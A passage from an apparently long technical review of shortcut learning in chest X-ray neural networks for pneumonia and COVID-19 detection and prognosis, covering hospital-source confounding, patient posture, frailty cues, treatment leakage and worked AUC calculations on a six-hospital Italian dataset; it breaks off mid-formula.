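When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the rates moved further apart, it did better in internal validation, but its accuracy at Indiana appeared to fall. The internal improvement is well established, but the decline at Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the best and worst Indiana results overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730).

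This experiment is the best evidence that networks use differences between hospitals, but it doesn't rule out that they also use signs in the lungs. A network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned to use differences between hospitals, and it still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.717 at NIH and 0.756 at Indiana. The network trained only at NIH scored 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 at Indiana. All four AUCs are modest but well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

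*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports much larger drops for seven kinds of network trained to recognise normal X-rays and five conditions, including pneumonia. All the images were PA, so differences in projection cannot be the cause. The networks trained on images from a Boston hospital had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89 on that hospital's images but only 0.50 to 0.58 on Stanford's, although the same software had labelled both collections.

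Scores also varied widely among the seven networks trained at Stanford on the same data. They ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 on Spanish images, and two networks scored higher on those images than on Stanford's. How well a model transfers therefore also depends on the network's design, in ways that are hard to predict.

### When the source gives away the answer

In the study by Zech and colleagues, the hospital was an imperfect clue to whether an image showed pneumonia, since most Mount Sinai images did not. In early datasets for detecting COVID-19, the source of an image was an almost perfect clue to whether it was a COVID-19 case. Few research groups had access to hospital data in 2020, so researchers usually took COVID-19 images from small new collections and comparison images from large older ones.

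COVIDx, one of the most popular datasets, shows how this worked. In the version that Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, used, with one image per patient, the images came from these sources:

| Source | Normal | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), before the pandemic | 8,851 | 6,012 | 0 |
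| The public collection of Cohen and colleagues | 0 | 28 | 289 |
| Three other small collections | 0 | 0 | 132 |

A network that learned only to recognise RSNA images and labelled everything else COVID-19 would correctly label all 421 patients with COVID-19 and mislabel only 28 of the 14,891 others, giving an AUC of 0.999. Training on these data therefore rewards recognising the source at least as much as recognising the disease.

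The sources were easy to distinguish. Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, found disc-shaped markers throughout one of the COVID-19 collections. The RSNA images were 1,024 pixels across and those from another source were 299, and resizing them to match can leave visible traces. The labels were also poor. Of the 4,305 RSNA images that COVIDx presented as pneumonia, only 264 had that label in the original data. The rest showed other problems, such as masses or fluid around the lungs.

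Roberts and colleagues call such collections "Frankenstein" datasets, because people assemble them from other datasets and release them under new names. A researcher who combines two of them may not realise that they share images. Copies of one X-ray can then be in both the training and test sets, which inflates the measured accuracy further.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, showed that a network can recognise the source of an X-ray even when most of the lungs are hidden. They covered the centre of each image with a black square, then trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections.

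The pair then trained networks on the same blacked-out images to distinguish COVID-19 from other X-rays, and tested them with comparison images from a collection left out of training. The AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.68 for two collections. For the third, a collection of children's X-rays, it was about 0.4, worse than guessing. The image borders had indicated which source an X-ray came from, and this no longer helped when the source changed.

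Near-perfect accuracy should have made researchers suspicious, because COVID-19 is hard to detect on an X-ray. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists achieved an AUC of 0.67 and an algorithm achieved 0.68.

Harkness and colleagues retrained three well-known detection models on COVIDx to sort images into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. The models were right on 86% to 88% of COVIDx test images, 35% to 43% of test images from other public sources, and 22% to 45% of images from a hospital trust in Leeds. Of the 1,369 Leeds images, 611 showed patients with COVID-19, so labelling every image COVID-19 would have been right 45% of the time. Part of the fall reflects a harder task, since COVIDx compares the sick with people whose X-rays are normal, while the Leeds comparison group was simply patients without pneumonia. But a model that had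 learned to recognise COVID-19 should still have scored above 45%.

Trivedi and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut during training. Their baseline model had an AUC of 0.97 on COVIDx, averaged over the three categories, and 0.55 on images from hospitals in China. They then added a second classifier, which learned to name the source of each image from the network's internal features. Training adjusted those features to reduce

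error = disease loss − λ × source loss

The disease loss is small when the network identifies the disease correctly, and the source loss is large when the second classifier fails to identify the source. The setting λ controls how much the source loss counts. The best features under this rule reveal the disease but not the source.

After the change, the AUC for identifying the source fell from 0.94 to 0.56. As the shortcut explanation predicts, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on COVIDx but rose from 0.55 to 0.68 on the Chinese images. The model's COVIDx accuracy had depended partly on information about the source, which misled it on the Chinese images. Hiding everything outside the lungs and evening out the contrast worked less well. Accuracy on the Chinese images was 0.65, and the source was still easy to identify (AUC 0.85).

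### The University of Washington study

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) is the best-known study of shortcuts in COVID-19 detection. They suspected that published models were affected by what they call worst-case confounding, in which all positive images come from one dataset and all negative images from another.

The university's Allen School of computer science reports that the researchers trained several networks on data they had combined in the same way as the published work. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same data, but their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset that represented new hospitals.

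The team then looked for the features responsible, using saliency maps and a network that generates images. These methods have weaknesses. The detection models relied on text markers and the patient's position. The saliency maps also highlighted laterality tokens (markers showing left or right), the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them.

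Networks trained on the second dataset lost accuracy on outside data in much the same way, so drawing both groups of patients from similar places did not prevent this drop in accuracy. The researchers had expected this dataset to contain fewer shortcuts because it came from a single region.

### Seen and unseen sources

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* after removing several of the more obvious shortcuts. They avoided comparison groups of children and images copied from journal articles, and cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs, which removed most of the writing in the corners.

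The team used 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, from Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,069 X-rays of patients with other pneumonias, from two American collections and one Spanish one. All of the comparison images predated COVID-19. The team chose pneumonia patients because they should be the hardest to distinguish from COVID-19 patients.

When the researchers mixed all the sources and held some images back for testing, the best model had an AUC of 0.997. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, they call this "suspiciously high", given how hard radiologists find the task. They therefore trained new models with only one source for each group and tested them on those sources and on new ones.

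The first of these models was trained on German COVID-19 images and American pneumonia images. It scored 1.00 on held-out images from the same two sources, but there were only 30 of these, 10 of them from patients with COVID-19. It scored 0.38 on 947 images from the other sources.

A score of 0.38 is worse than guessing and means the model tended to rate the new pneumonia images as more likely to show COVID-19 than the new COVID-19 images. This could happen if the new pneumonia images looked more like the German ones in contrast or framing. The score is hard to explain if the model was responding to COVID-19 in the lungs.

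Ben Ahmed and colleagues took both groups for the second model from the health system of Spain's Valencia region, where one team had prepared both collections in the same way. The model scored 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on new ones. This suggests that it had learned something about the disease, although most of its apparent accuracy still came from something else.

In the two Valencian collections, the pneumonia images came from one hospital between 2009 and 2017, while the COVID-19 images came from 11 hospitals in early 2020. A network could still separate the groups by recognising the hospital or the age of the equipment. For each patient with COVID-19, the team also chose an image from the most severe stage of the illness, when the patient was more likely to be lying down.

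The researchers also tried to adapt the first model to new sources by giving it a little extra training on 80 Spanish COVID-19 images and 80 American pneumonia images. These came from collections that the model had not seen, and its accuracy on those collections improved. The researchers suggest that such training may teach a model to ignore features specific to each source. However, each group of 80 images again came from a single source, so the model may simply have learned to recognise two more collections. Saliency maps did not show which explanation was correct.

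### Detection models that held up

All of these failures involved datasets in which X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*, avoided this. They used 17,537 X-rays of 8,066 patients from five hospitals in one health system, Henry Ford Health in Michigan. Patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same period, March to September 2020, and all had taken a COVID-19 test within a week of the X-ray.

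The resulting detection model had an AUC of 0.82 on patients from October 2020 at the same hospitals, 0.81 on patients from 11 Spanish hospitals, 0.82 in Wisconsin and 0.79 on a collection from several American institutions. The team kept the threshold for a positive result fixed, and specificity stayed between 91% and 95% everywhere. Sensitivity was only about 50%, so the model missed about half of the cases. The test was also somewhat easier than real practice because another model had first removed X-rays without visible abnormalities.

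Different equipment had little effect on the model's performance. In Wisconsin, 85% of the images came from Philips machines, which had supplied at most 2% of the training images. Even versions trained on just 100 patients transferred well, with an average AUC of 0.73 at the Michigan hospitals and 0.70 to 0.73 elsewhere.

The Spanish test images came from the same regional project that had supplied Ben Ahmed and colleagues with COVID-19 images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues compared the COVID-19 patients with people X-rayed years earlier, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared them with patients from the same hospitals and months.

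A second model, described in *A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021), had a more mixed record. The team developed it for 12 hospitals in Minnesota, using COVID-19 images from March to June 2020, comparison images from October 2016 to early March 2020, and some public data. In July 2020 it detected COVID-19 at those hospitals with an AUC of 0.80. It scored 0.76 at Indiana University and 0.72 at Emory University in Georgia, but above 0.95 on public datasets.

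Differences in the comparison patients probably explain much of that spread. At Emory, patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same months. At Indiana, those without it came from 2019, so any change in equipment or practice since then could have helped the model. The public data combined COVID-19 images from 2020 with older images from entirely different hospitals, and the team had trained the model on some of the public images. The same model could therefore look mediocre at Emory and almost perfect elsewhere.

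But new equipment can't explain every fall in accuracy. The model's AUC was about 0.70 when it began running on live data at the hospitals in Minnesota, which had supplied most of its training data. The live data came only from patients whose COVID-19 status was unknown or negative. Sun and colleagues found that the model performed poorly on mild cases, which may show little on an X-ray.

Setting the detection studies side by side makes the pattern clearer. The figures for COVIDx are those of Trivedi and colleagues' baseline model:

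| COVID-19 images | Comparison images | AUC on familiar sources | AUC on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx: small public collections | Almost all from one older collection | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| One German hospital | An American hospital, before the pandemic | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, 2020 | Valencia region, 2009–2017 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Mainly Minnesota, 2020 | Mainly the same hospitals, 2016–2020 | 0.80 | 0.72–0.76 |
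| Michigan, 2020 | The same hospitals and months | 0.82 | 0.79–0.82 |

The more similar the sources of the two groups' images were, the less accurate the model appeared on test images from those sources and the more accurate it was on images from elsewhere. The studies also differ in other ways, including their size and the difficulty of the comparison, so the table is weaker evidence than the experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only the pneumonia rates. But both suggest that detection models relied heavily on an image's source when it indicated the diagnosis, and much less when it did not.

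Collecting both groups at the same hospitals does not remove all differences in equipment. Ben Ahmed and colleagues point out that a hospital may reserve one machine for its COVID-19 ward, and the network could learn to recognise that machine. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), several members of the Michigan model's team showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 detection.

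A shortcut of this kind would probably fail at other hospitals, so the Michigan model's steady results count against it, but they are much weaker evidence against a shortcut that exists everywhere. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that DeGrave and colleagues' networks had learned the patient's scanning position, and that good results on external data do not guarantee a reliable model. If most hospitals X-ray their sicker patients in bed, a network that relies on position can remain accurate at hospitals outside its training data.

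## The view that the models read the patient's frailty and the care already given

On this view, prognosis models work largely by estimating how frail patients are and how much care they are already receiving. A chest X-ray contains clues to both, including the patient's position, signs of age, sex, build and chronic disease, and the tubes and wires of treatment that has already begun. None of these clues is damage from COVID-19 or a product of the hospital's equipment or record-keeping.

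### What an image reveals about a patient

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, measured how well networks can recognise patients' characteristics. The X-rays came from 1,296 patients who developed acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital in 2017 and 2018, before COVID-19. The networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.96, obesity with 0.91 and pacemakers with 0.97. They were worse at identifying patients aged 63 or older (0.72), but the AUC for age was 0.90 and 0.95 on two much larger public collections. Saliency maps, which mark the regions that most influenced a network's output, suggested that the networks used bones and joints to estimate age.

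A network can also appear to detect something that an X-ray cannot show. In one public collection, a network predicted whether patients had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Age alone predicted this equally well, so the network had probably just detected age.

A COVID-19 prognosis model could profit from the same ability, since age predicted death in Brescia more strongly than the radiologists' lung scores did.

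### Predicting COVID-19 deaths from chronic illness

Pyrros and colleagues tested this idea by training a network to predict chronic illness, without using any data on COVID-19 outcomes. They developed it on 14,121 PA X-rays that a large outpatient practice near Chicago took between 2010 and 2019. The network predicted each patient's age, sex and six conditions: heart failure, irregular heartbeat, vascular disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), severe obesity and diabetes with complications. It also predicted a risk score that the American Medicare programme calculates from a patient's diagnoses to forecast the cost of care.

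The team then applied the network to two groups of people with COVID-19: 413 outpatients from the same practice, 4 of whom died, and 487 patients from the emergency department of a Chicago university hospital, 58 of whom died. Across all the conditions, the network's AUC was 0.85 for the outpatients and 0.76 for the hospital patients. It transferred well for severe obesity (0.91 and 0.86) but less well for heart failure (0.84 and 0.71).

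The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict death from the network's outputs for the hospital patients. Its AUC was 0.76 (95% interval 0.70–0.82), similar to that of networks trained directly on COVID-19 outcomes. Nearly all of the patients' images were portable AP X-rays from one hospital, so neither the projection nor a difference between hospitals can explain the result. This result is the best evidence that a prognosis model could work mainly by recognising frailty.

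The AUC is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the variables, fitted the model and measured the AUC using the same 58 deaths. The fitted model also looks odd. Each additional point in the predicted Medicare score multiplied the odds of death by 35, while higher predictions of heart failure, COPD and diabetes each cut the odds by more than 90%, even though these illnesses do not protect people from COVID-19. The disease predictions overlap heavily with the Medicare score, so they probably served to correct it, and such corrections often fit the original patients better than new ones.

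The result also does not rule out that lung damage influenced the predictions. The network had learned from X-rays of people without COVID-19, but cloudy lungs could still have raised its estimate of conditions such as heart failure, which can also cause fluid in the lungs. Its predicted Medicare scores correlated only weakly with the hospital patients' recorded scores (0.36), so something other than known illness may have contributed to the predictions of death.

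Pyrros and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.84 for both groups together and take it as a sign that the model generalises. But 46% of the pairs used to calculate that AUC compare a hospital patient who died with an outpatient who survived. Predicting death for every hospital patient and survival for every outpatient would give an AUC of 0.71, because it would be correct for 58 of the 62 deaths and 409 of the 838 survivors. The groups' images also differed in projection and file format, and the hospital's X-rays were marked "PORTABLE".

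The researchers tested whether some of these differences affected the predictions. Adding similar white lettering to the outpatients' images made no significant difference, and neither did changing the file format. When they covered small squares of each image in turn, the heart and aorta had the most influence on the Medicare score. These checks make a lettering shortcut unlikely, but they don't address the larger appearance of the heart in AP images. This larger appearance could have raised the hospital patients' scores as a group and inflated the AUC for the combined data, though not the AUC of 0.76 within the hospital.

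### Radiologists' general impression

If X-rays contain signs of general health, radiologists should be able to see some of them. Weiss, Taron and colleagues (2021), in *Radiologists can visually predict mortality risk*, tested this with X-rays of current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 who had joined a lung cancer screening trial between 2002 and 2004. The outcome was death within six years, and the study was not about COVID-19.

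Two radiologists together assessed three sets of 100 X-rays. Half the people in each set had died. In the first set, the radiologists listed specific findings, such as emphysema or an enlarged heart, but neither the presence nor the number of these findings predicted death. Their overall impression of how far the image departed from a healthy one predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.60. For practice, they rated the second set on a five-point scale instead and then learned who had died. On the third set, their AUC was 0.68 (0.58–0.78), and that of a network trained on more than 80,000 images was 0.67 (0.57–0.77).

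The similar AUCs suggest that the network had no great advantage over the radiologists, but it is less clear that both used the same signs. Weiss and colleagues report that the radiologists and the network agreed to within one category for 82% of people, but given how often each used the five categories, they would have agreed that closely for about 69% by chance. Among the 50 people who died, the radiologists rated 39 as high risk, the network rated 38, and 30 were rated high risk by both. Two unrelated methods that rated 39 and 38 of these people as high risk would also be expected to overlap on about 30. With only 100 people and one pair of readers, the study cannot establish whether the radiologists and the network used the same signs.

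*Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs* (Lu, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) presented the network, whose predictions remained associated with death after adjustment for radiologists' findings and standard risk factors. *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs* describes a later model for death from lung disease, which likewise improved on estimates that already included age and smoking. An X-ray can therefore add information about a person's health to what is in the notes. But both models predict death over years, and over a few weeks of COVID-19 the acute illness should matter more.

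### When a patient's characteristics mislead a model

Jabbour and colleagues showed how these characteristics can become shortcuts, though their task was to diagnose heart failure, not to detect COVID-19 or predict its outcomes. They selected the training data so that a characteristic matched the diagnosis exactly. In one version, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every other patient was younger. Age and heart failure were unrelated in the 111 test patients.

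Networks trained on such data usually did worse than networks trained on a similar number of patients without the artificial link. When sex matched the diagnosis, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66 instead of 0.81. The same manipulation reduced the AUC for pneumonia from 0.78 to 0.53 in one public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the other. Performance didn't drop only when the artificial link was with pacemakers, but few patients had a pacemaker.

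The team's remedy relies on a second diagnosis for which the data do not contain the misleading link:

1. Train the network on large public collections of chest X-rays.
2. Train the whole network to diagnose pneumonia in patients among whom pneumonia is unrelated to the characteristic, such as age.
3. Fix all the layers except the last, so that the features the network extracts from an image can no longer change.
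4. Train the last layer to diagnose heart failure on the data with the misleading link.

The network's prediction is f(e(X; θ); w), where X is the image, e extracts the features using weights θ, and f is the last layer, with weights w. The pneumonia data determine θ, which contains most of the network's weights, and the heart failure data can change only w. The network therefore has to diagnose heart failure from features that were useful for pneumonia, such as signs of fluid in the lungs.

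The table compares this method with ordinary training of the whole network, which started from weights learned on everyday photographs. The last two columns show how well the characteristic could still be identified from the heart failure score.

| Characteristic linked to heart failure in training | AUC for heart failure, ordinary training | AUC for heart failure, remedy | AUC for the characteristic, ordinary training | AUC for the characteristic, remedy |
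|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 63 or older | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Female sex | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Obesity | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The remedy improved the diagnosis in every case, but the scores still contained a good deal of information about the patient's characteristics. Some of the improvement came from the public X-rays. For sex, training the whole network after that first step gave 0.71, almost as high as with the full method.

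Applying the method to COVID-19 prognosis would be difficult. Jabbour and colleagues found that it still helped when the pneumonia data contained a weak version of the misleading link, but much less when the link was strong. Researchers would therefore need a related task in which age, for instance, had little connection with the label. They also might not want to remove age. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a correlation that holds across populations can be useful, and older people are more likely to die of COVID-19.

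### Which features are worth using

Whether a feature is a problem depends partly on whether its link to the outcome holds at other hospitals. It also depends on whether the feature tells the doctor anything new. Age, a supine posture, a breathing tube and a style of laterality marker give quite different answers:

| Feature | Does its link to death hold at another hospital? | Does it tell the doctor anything new? |
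|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, largely | No |
| Supine posture | Partly, depending on local habits | No |
| Breathing tube | Yes, largely, though its strength depends on who receives one | No |
| Marker style | No | No |

Tests of clinical models show that patients' characteristics can still predict death when a model is used in another country. Van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability*, tested two models that used age, vital signs and blood tests but no X-rays. On patients from late 2020, the Dutch model predicted death with an AUC of 0.82 in the Netherlands and 0.78 in New York. The New York model scored 0.77 in New York and 0.81 in the Netherlands, though it overestimated the risk in both places. A network that estimates age from the bones might transfer about as well, but doctors can already get the patient's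 age from the record.

Researchers have measured the link between posture and severity at six Italian hospitals, but posture is less dependable because that link varies with local habits. External validation can expose a model that relies on marker styles, but a model that relies on age or breathing tubes may pass. Testing whether such a model adds anything requires comparing its predictions with what the doctor already knows.

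A chest X-ray could reliably show signs of chronic illness that are missing from the patient's notes. In the Chicago hospital, 18% of the patients had a recorded Medicare score of zero. Pyrros and colleagues note that some of them may have had no documented illness and others may have had no records at that hospital. If a patient arrives confused and without a medical history, an enlarged heart on the X-ray could be valuable information. Models that read frailty could therefore still be useful, though much of their accuracy may come from information already in the patient's notes.

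### Outcomes that record doctors' decisions

The table concerns death. For intubation or intensive care, even the link with age can reverse. In the Dutch data of van Klaveren and colleagues, a COVID-19 patient's chance of entering intensive care fell with age after 70, because hospitals had a policy of not admitting older patients. The researchers therefore excluded patients aged 70 and over when testing intensive care predictions on the Dutch data.

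A network trained on such admissions would learn to give a frail 85-year-old a low score. The score might correctly predict that doctors will not admit the patient, but it would badly mislead a doctor who read it as a sign of mild illness. The prediction would also be wrong at a hospital that admits such patients.

*Regional differences in triage decisions affect hospital mortality among frail COVID-19 patients* (Minnema, Sablerolles and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,434 patients at 63 centres in 11 European countries during the first wave. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of entering intensive care were 1.64 times as high for frail patients in Italy, Spain and Portugal as for frail patients further north (95% interval 1.10–2.46). Their odds of dying in hospital were not clearly different (odds ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.74–1.66). The study did not measure illness severity, so differences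 in severity may explain part of the gap in admissions.

Admissions to intensive care also varied within countries. *Nationwide analysis of hospital admissions and outcomes of patients with SARS-CoV-2 infection* covers 68,193 COVID-19 patients in Austria. Patients aged 55 to 74 were the most likely to be admitted to intensive care. The odds of admission were 1.78 times as high in the south as in the east, and were lowest in the half-year with the most cases. A shortage of beds would have this last effect, but the mix of patients may also have changed.

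Intubation has the same problem. According to *Same but Different*, several official guidelines at first recommended early intubation to limit the spread of the virus, but doctors later used masks and high-flow oxygen more. *The timing of intubation and principles of ICU care in COVID-19* reports that intubation rates ranged from 3.2% to 88% across studies, most likely because patients, settings and criteria differed.

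Researchers can separate local practice from differences between patients by estimating the same patient's risk at different hospitals. Dumas, Demoule and colleagues (2019) did this before the pandemic for people with weakened immune systems and respiratory failure, in *Center effect in intubation risk in critically ill immunocompromised patients*. In one group of 17 intensive care units, a typical patient's estimated risk of intubation ranged from 46% to 70%. In a trial that set criteria for intubation in advance, it still ranged from 28% to 55% across 31 units.

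The effect is sometimes smaller. *Patterns and outcomes of real-world high-flow nasal cannula use* attributes 80.5% of the variation in intubation within one American hospital system to measured characteristics of the patients and their illnesses. For the same patient without COVID-19, the estimated risk ranged only from 30.3% to 38.9%. Intubation decisions therefore contain a lot of information about illness, so a prognosis model that predicts them can learn something medical.

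A model can still appear accurate without anyone knowing how much of that accuracy reflects the illness. *Predicting intensive care need for COVID-19 patients using deep learning* counts patients as needing intensive care if they were intubated or received intensive care, and reports an AUC of 0.78 for predictions 24 hours ahead. The model therefore predicts who received this care rather than who needed it. Outcomes that also count deaths, like those in New York and Milan, reduce the problem because they include patients who die on an ordinary ward.

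*Deep Learning With Chest Radiographs for Making Prognoses in Patients With COVID-19* reports external-test AUCs of 0.60 for a hospital stay of two weeks or less, 0.65 for receiving oxygen and 0.78 for developing acute respiratory distress syndrome. The model did best on the outcome closest to lung disease, which favours the view that it read the lungs. However, doctors diagnose this syndrome partly from opacities on chest images, which makes it easier to predict from an X-ray.

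### Images taken after treatment has begun

Decisions about care can affect a model's input as well as the outcome. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) showed how useful records of such decisions are for predicting outcomes, using 42.9 million American hospital admissions from before the pandemic and no images. The network was given basic details about each patient and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day, such as tests and drugs, but no test results. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records from two hospitals.

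The network could do this because doctors order more tests and treatments when they are worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe such a model as looking over the doctor's shoulder. In their example, a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the normal result is reassuring, but a model that responds to the order still rates the patient as high risk.

An X-ray can also show that staff were worried about a patient. A portable image may mean that they thought the patient too ill to move, and electrodes on the chest mean that they were monitoring the heart. A prognosis model that uses these signs partly reproduces the staff's judgement. It may be accurate as long as they keep making that judgement, but it cannot alert them to something they have missed.

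The worst case is leakage, in which the input already contains the answer. The best-known example is about detecting collapsed lungs, not COVID-19. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network can identify many cases by finding the drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports that performance fell when images with drains were excluded, because the untreated patients, whom a detection model is supposed to find, were harder to identify.

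A breathing tube can play the same role in COVID-19 prognosis. Suppose 20 of 100 patients need intubation, and 8 of those 20 already have a tube visible on their X-rays. A network that detects only tubes would have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 100%, which gives an AUC of (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70. That is close to the published results for deterioration. Without those eight images, the same network would have an AUC of 0.50.

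If the outcome is death, a breathing tube in the image is not leakage in this strict sense, because the patient may still live. But the prediction comes too late to help decide whether to intubate, and a high score may only show that the patient is on a ventilator.

Shamout and colleagues excluded images taken after the outcome. This prevents most leakage only if the records are accurate, so someone also has to look at the images. Even if every image with a breathing tube were removed, others would still show oxygen tubing, electrodes and lines into large veins, which staff may have put in place because they already expected the patient to get worse.

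## How much could hospital and patient position alone explain? A six-hospital Italian study

In the mixed-source detection datasets, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from was almost enough to tell whether the patient had COVID-19. In a prognosis dataset every patient has COVID-19, so recognising the hospital helps a network predict outcomes only as far as they differ between hospitals.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients with COVID-19. If 25 die at each, a network that predicts death from the hospital alone has an AUC of 0.5. If 40 die at the first hospital and 10 at the second, the network can give everyone at the first a higher score. The first hospital then accounts for 40 of the 50 deaths and the second for 90 of the 150 survivors, so the AUC is (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70. Each hospital's patient count and outcomes are therefore enough to calculate how much the hospital alone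 could explain. *AIforCOVID* (Soda, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021) reports these numbers for six Italian hospitals and tests several prognosis models.

### The patients and the outcome

The dataset covers 820 adults who came to the hospitals with COVID-19 between March and June 2020. Each has one frontal X-ray taken at admission, along with clinical data such as age, blood tests and other illnesses. The team replaced the hospitals' names with letters.

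The models had to classify patients as "mild" or "severe". The 384 mild patients went home or stayed in hospital without breathing support. Of the 436 severe patients, 168 died. The other 268 were labelled severe because of a treatment decision, with 79 sent to intensive care and 189 given non-invasive ventilation, in which a machine assists breathing without a tube in the windpipe.

The table gives the published shares for each hospital. The numbers of severe and mild patients follow from them.

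| Hospital | Patients | Mild share | Severe / mild patients | AP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 29.2% | 85 / 35 | 81.67% |
| B | 104 | 56.7% | 45 / 59 | 97.12% |
| C | 31 | 25.8% | 23 / 8 | 90.32% |
| D | 139 | 54.7% | 63 / 76 | 38.85% |
| E | 101 | 54.5% | 46 / 55 | 87.13% |
| F | 325 | 46.5% | 174 / 151 | 98.46% |
| All | 820 | 46.8% | 436 / 384 | 83.72% |

(The hospitals' own AP shares imply 84.0% overall, slightly more than the published 83.72%.)

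More than 70% of the patients at hospitals A and C had a severe outcome, compared with 43% to 54% at the other four. The gap may reflect case mix, different practices in giving breathing support, or recruitment. The team did not enrol patients at random but aimed for two outcome groups of roughly equal size, so the shares in the table are not the hospitals' true rates. If the recruiters also tried to balance the groups within each hospital, they made the hospitals look more alike than they were.

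### A model that knows only the hospital

Soda and colleagues did not test such a model, but their table has enough data to calculate its performance. The results below come from that calculation and do not appear in their paper.

Let the model score each patient by the share of severe outcomes at the patient's hospital. The order from highest to lowest is C (74.2%), A (70.8%), F (53.5%), E (45.5%), D (45.3%) and B (43.3%). Pairing every severe patient with every mild one gives 436 × 384 = 167,424 pairs, which fall into three groups:

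- In 80,620 pairs, the severe patient comes from the hospital with the higher score, so the model ranks the pair correctly.
- In 47,398 pairs, the severe patient comes from the hospital with the lower score, so the model gets the order wrong.
- In 39,406 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score. A tie counts as half.

The AUC is therefore (80,620 + 39,406 / 2) / 167,424, or about 0.60.

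Measuring accuracy requires a definite answer for each patient. The model's most accurate rule is to answer "severe" for everyone at hospitals A, C and F and "mild" for everyone else. This rule is right for 282 severe and 190 mild patients, or 57.6% of the total. Answering "severe" for all 820 patients would be right 53.2% of the time, so knowing the hospital adds only 36 correct answers.

Even these figures are slightly inflated, because the rule's ranking comes from the same patients used to score it. The order of E, D and B, which differ by about two percentage points, could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the same kind of rule reached an AUC of 0.861 in the pneumonia-detection data of Zech and colleagues.

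The hospital still has some predictive value alongside clinical data. *Automated prediction of COVID-19 severity upon admission by chest X-ray images* (Olar, Biricz and colleagues, 2023) used an enlarged version of the Italian dataset and included each patient's hospital as a model input. An analysis of two models found that being at a particular hospital was among the inputs that influenced their predictions, along with age, sex and lung severity scores. This suggests that the hospitals' outcomes differed in ways that the recorded clinical data did not fully explain.

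### A model that knows only whether the patient was lying down

Soda and colleagues recorded that 87% of the severe patients and 68% of the mild patients were supine for their X-ray. A model that classifies every supine patient as severe therefore has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 32%. Its AUC is (0.87 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.595, almost the same as for the hospital. Calculating from the published shares, it correctly classifies about 379 severe and 123 mild patients, an accuracy of 61%. Posture separates the groups poorly because most of the mild patients were also lying down.

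Hospital D took only 39% of its X-rays in the AP projection and hospital F took 98%, so an apparent effect of posture could in principle be a site effect. But the hospitals' AP shares had little relation to their outcomes. Hospitals B and D had nearly the same share of mild patients, although B used AP for almost everyone.

If projection were unrelated to outcome within each hospital, differences between hospitals alone would result in AP images for 84.8% of severe patients and 83.1% of mild ones. That gap is less than two points, compared with an observed gap of 19 points in supine posture. Projection and posture differ slightly, but most of the link between posture and outcome probably arises within hospitals, where sicker patients are more often lying down. A network that uses posture would then mainly be detecting how ill or frail a patient is, and only to a small extent where the patient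 was treated.

Hospital and posture together would also predict severity only weakly. A model using just these two clues would have an AUC of about 0.66, and its accuracy would still be about 61%. The paper does not break down posture by both hospital and outcome, so these estimates assume that the proportion of severe patients who were supine was the same at every hospital, and likewise for mild patients.

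### Why the AUC within each hospital matters

Only 39,406 of the 167,424 pairs, or 23.5%, consist of two patients from the same hospital. An AUC calculated on the pooled data therefore depends mostly on comparisons between patients in different hospitals:

pooled AUC = 0.235 × (AUC for same-hospital pairs) + 0.765 × (AUC for pairs from different hospitals)

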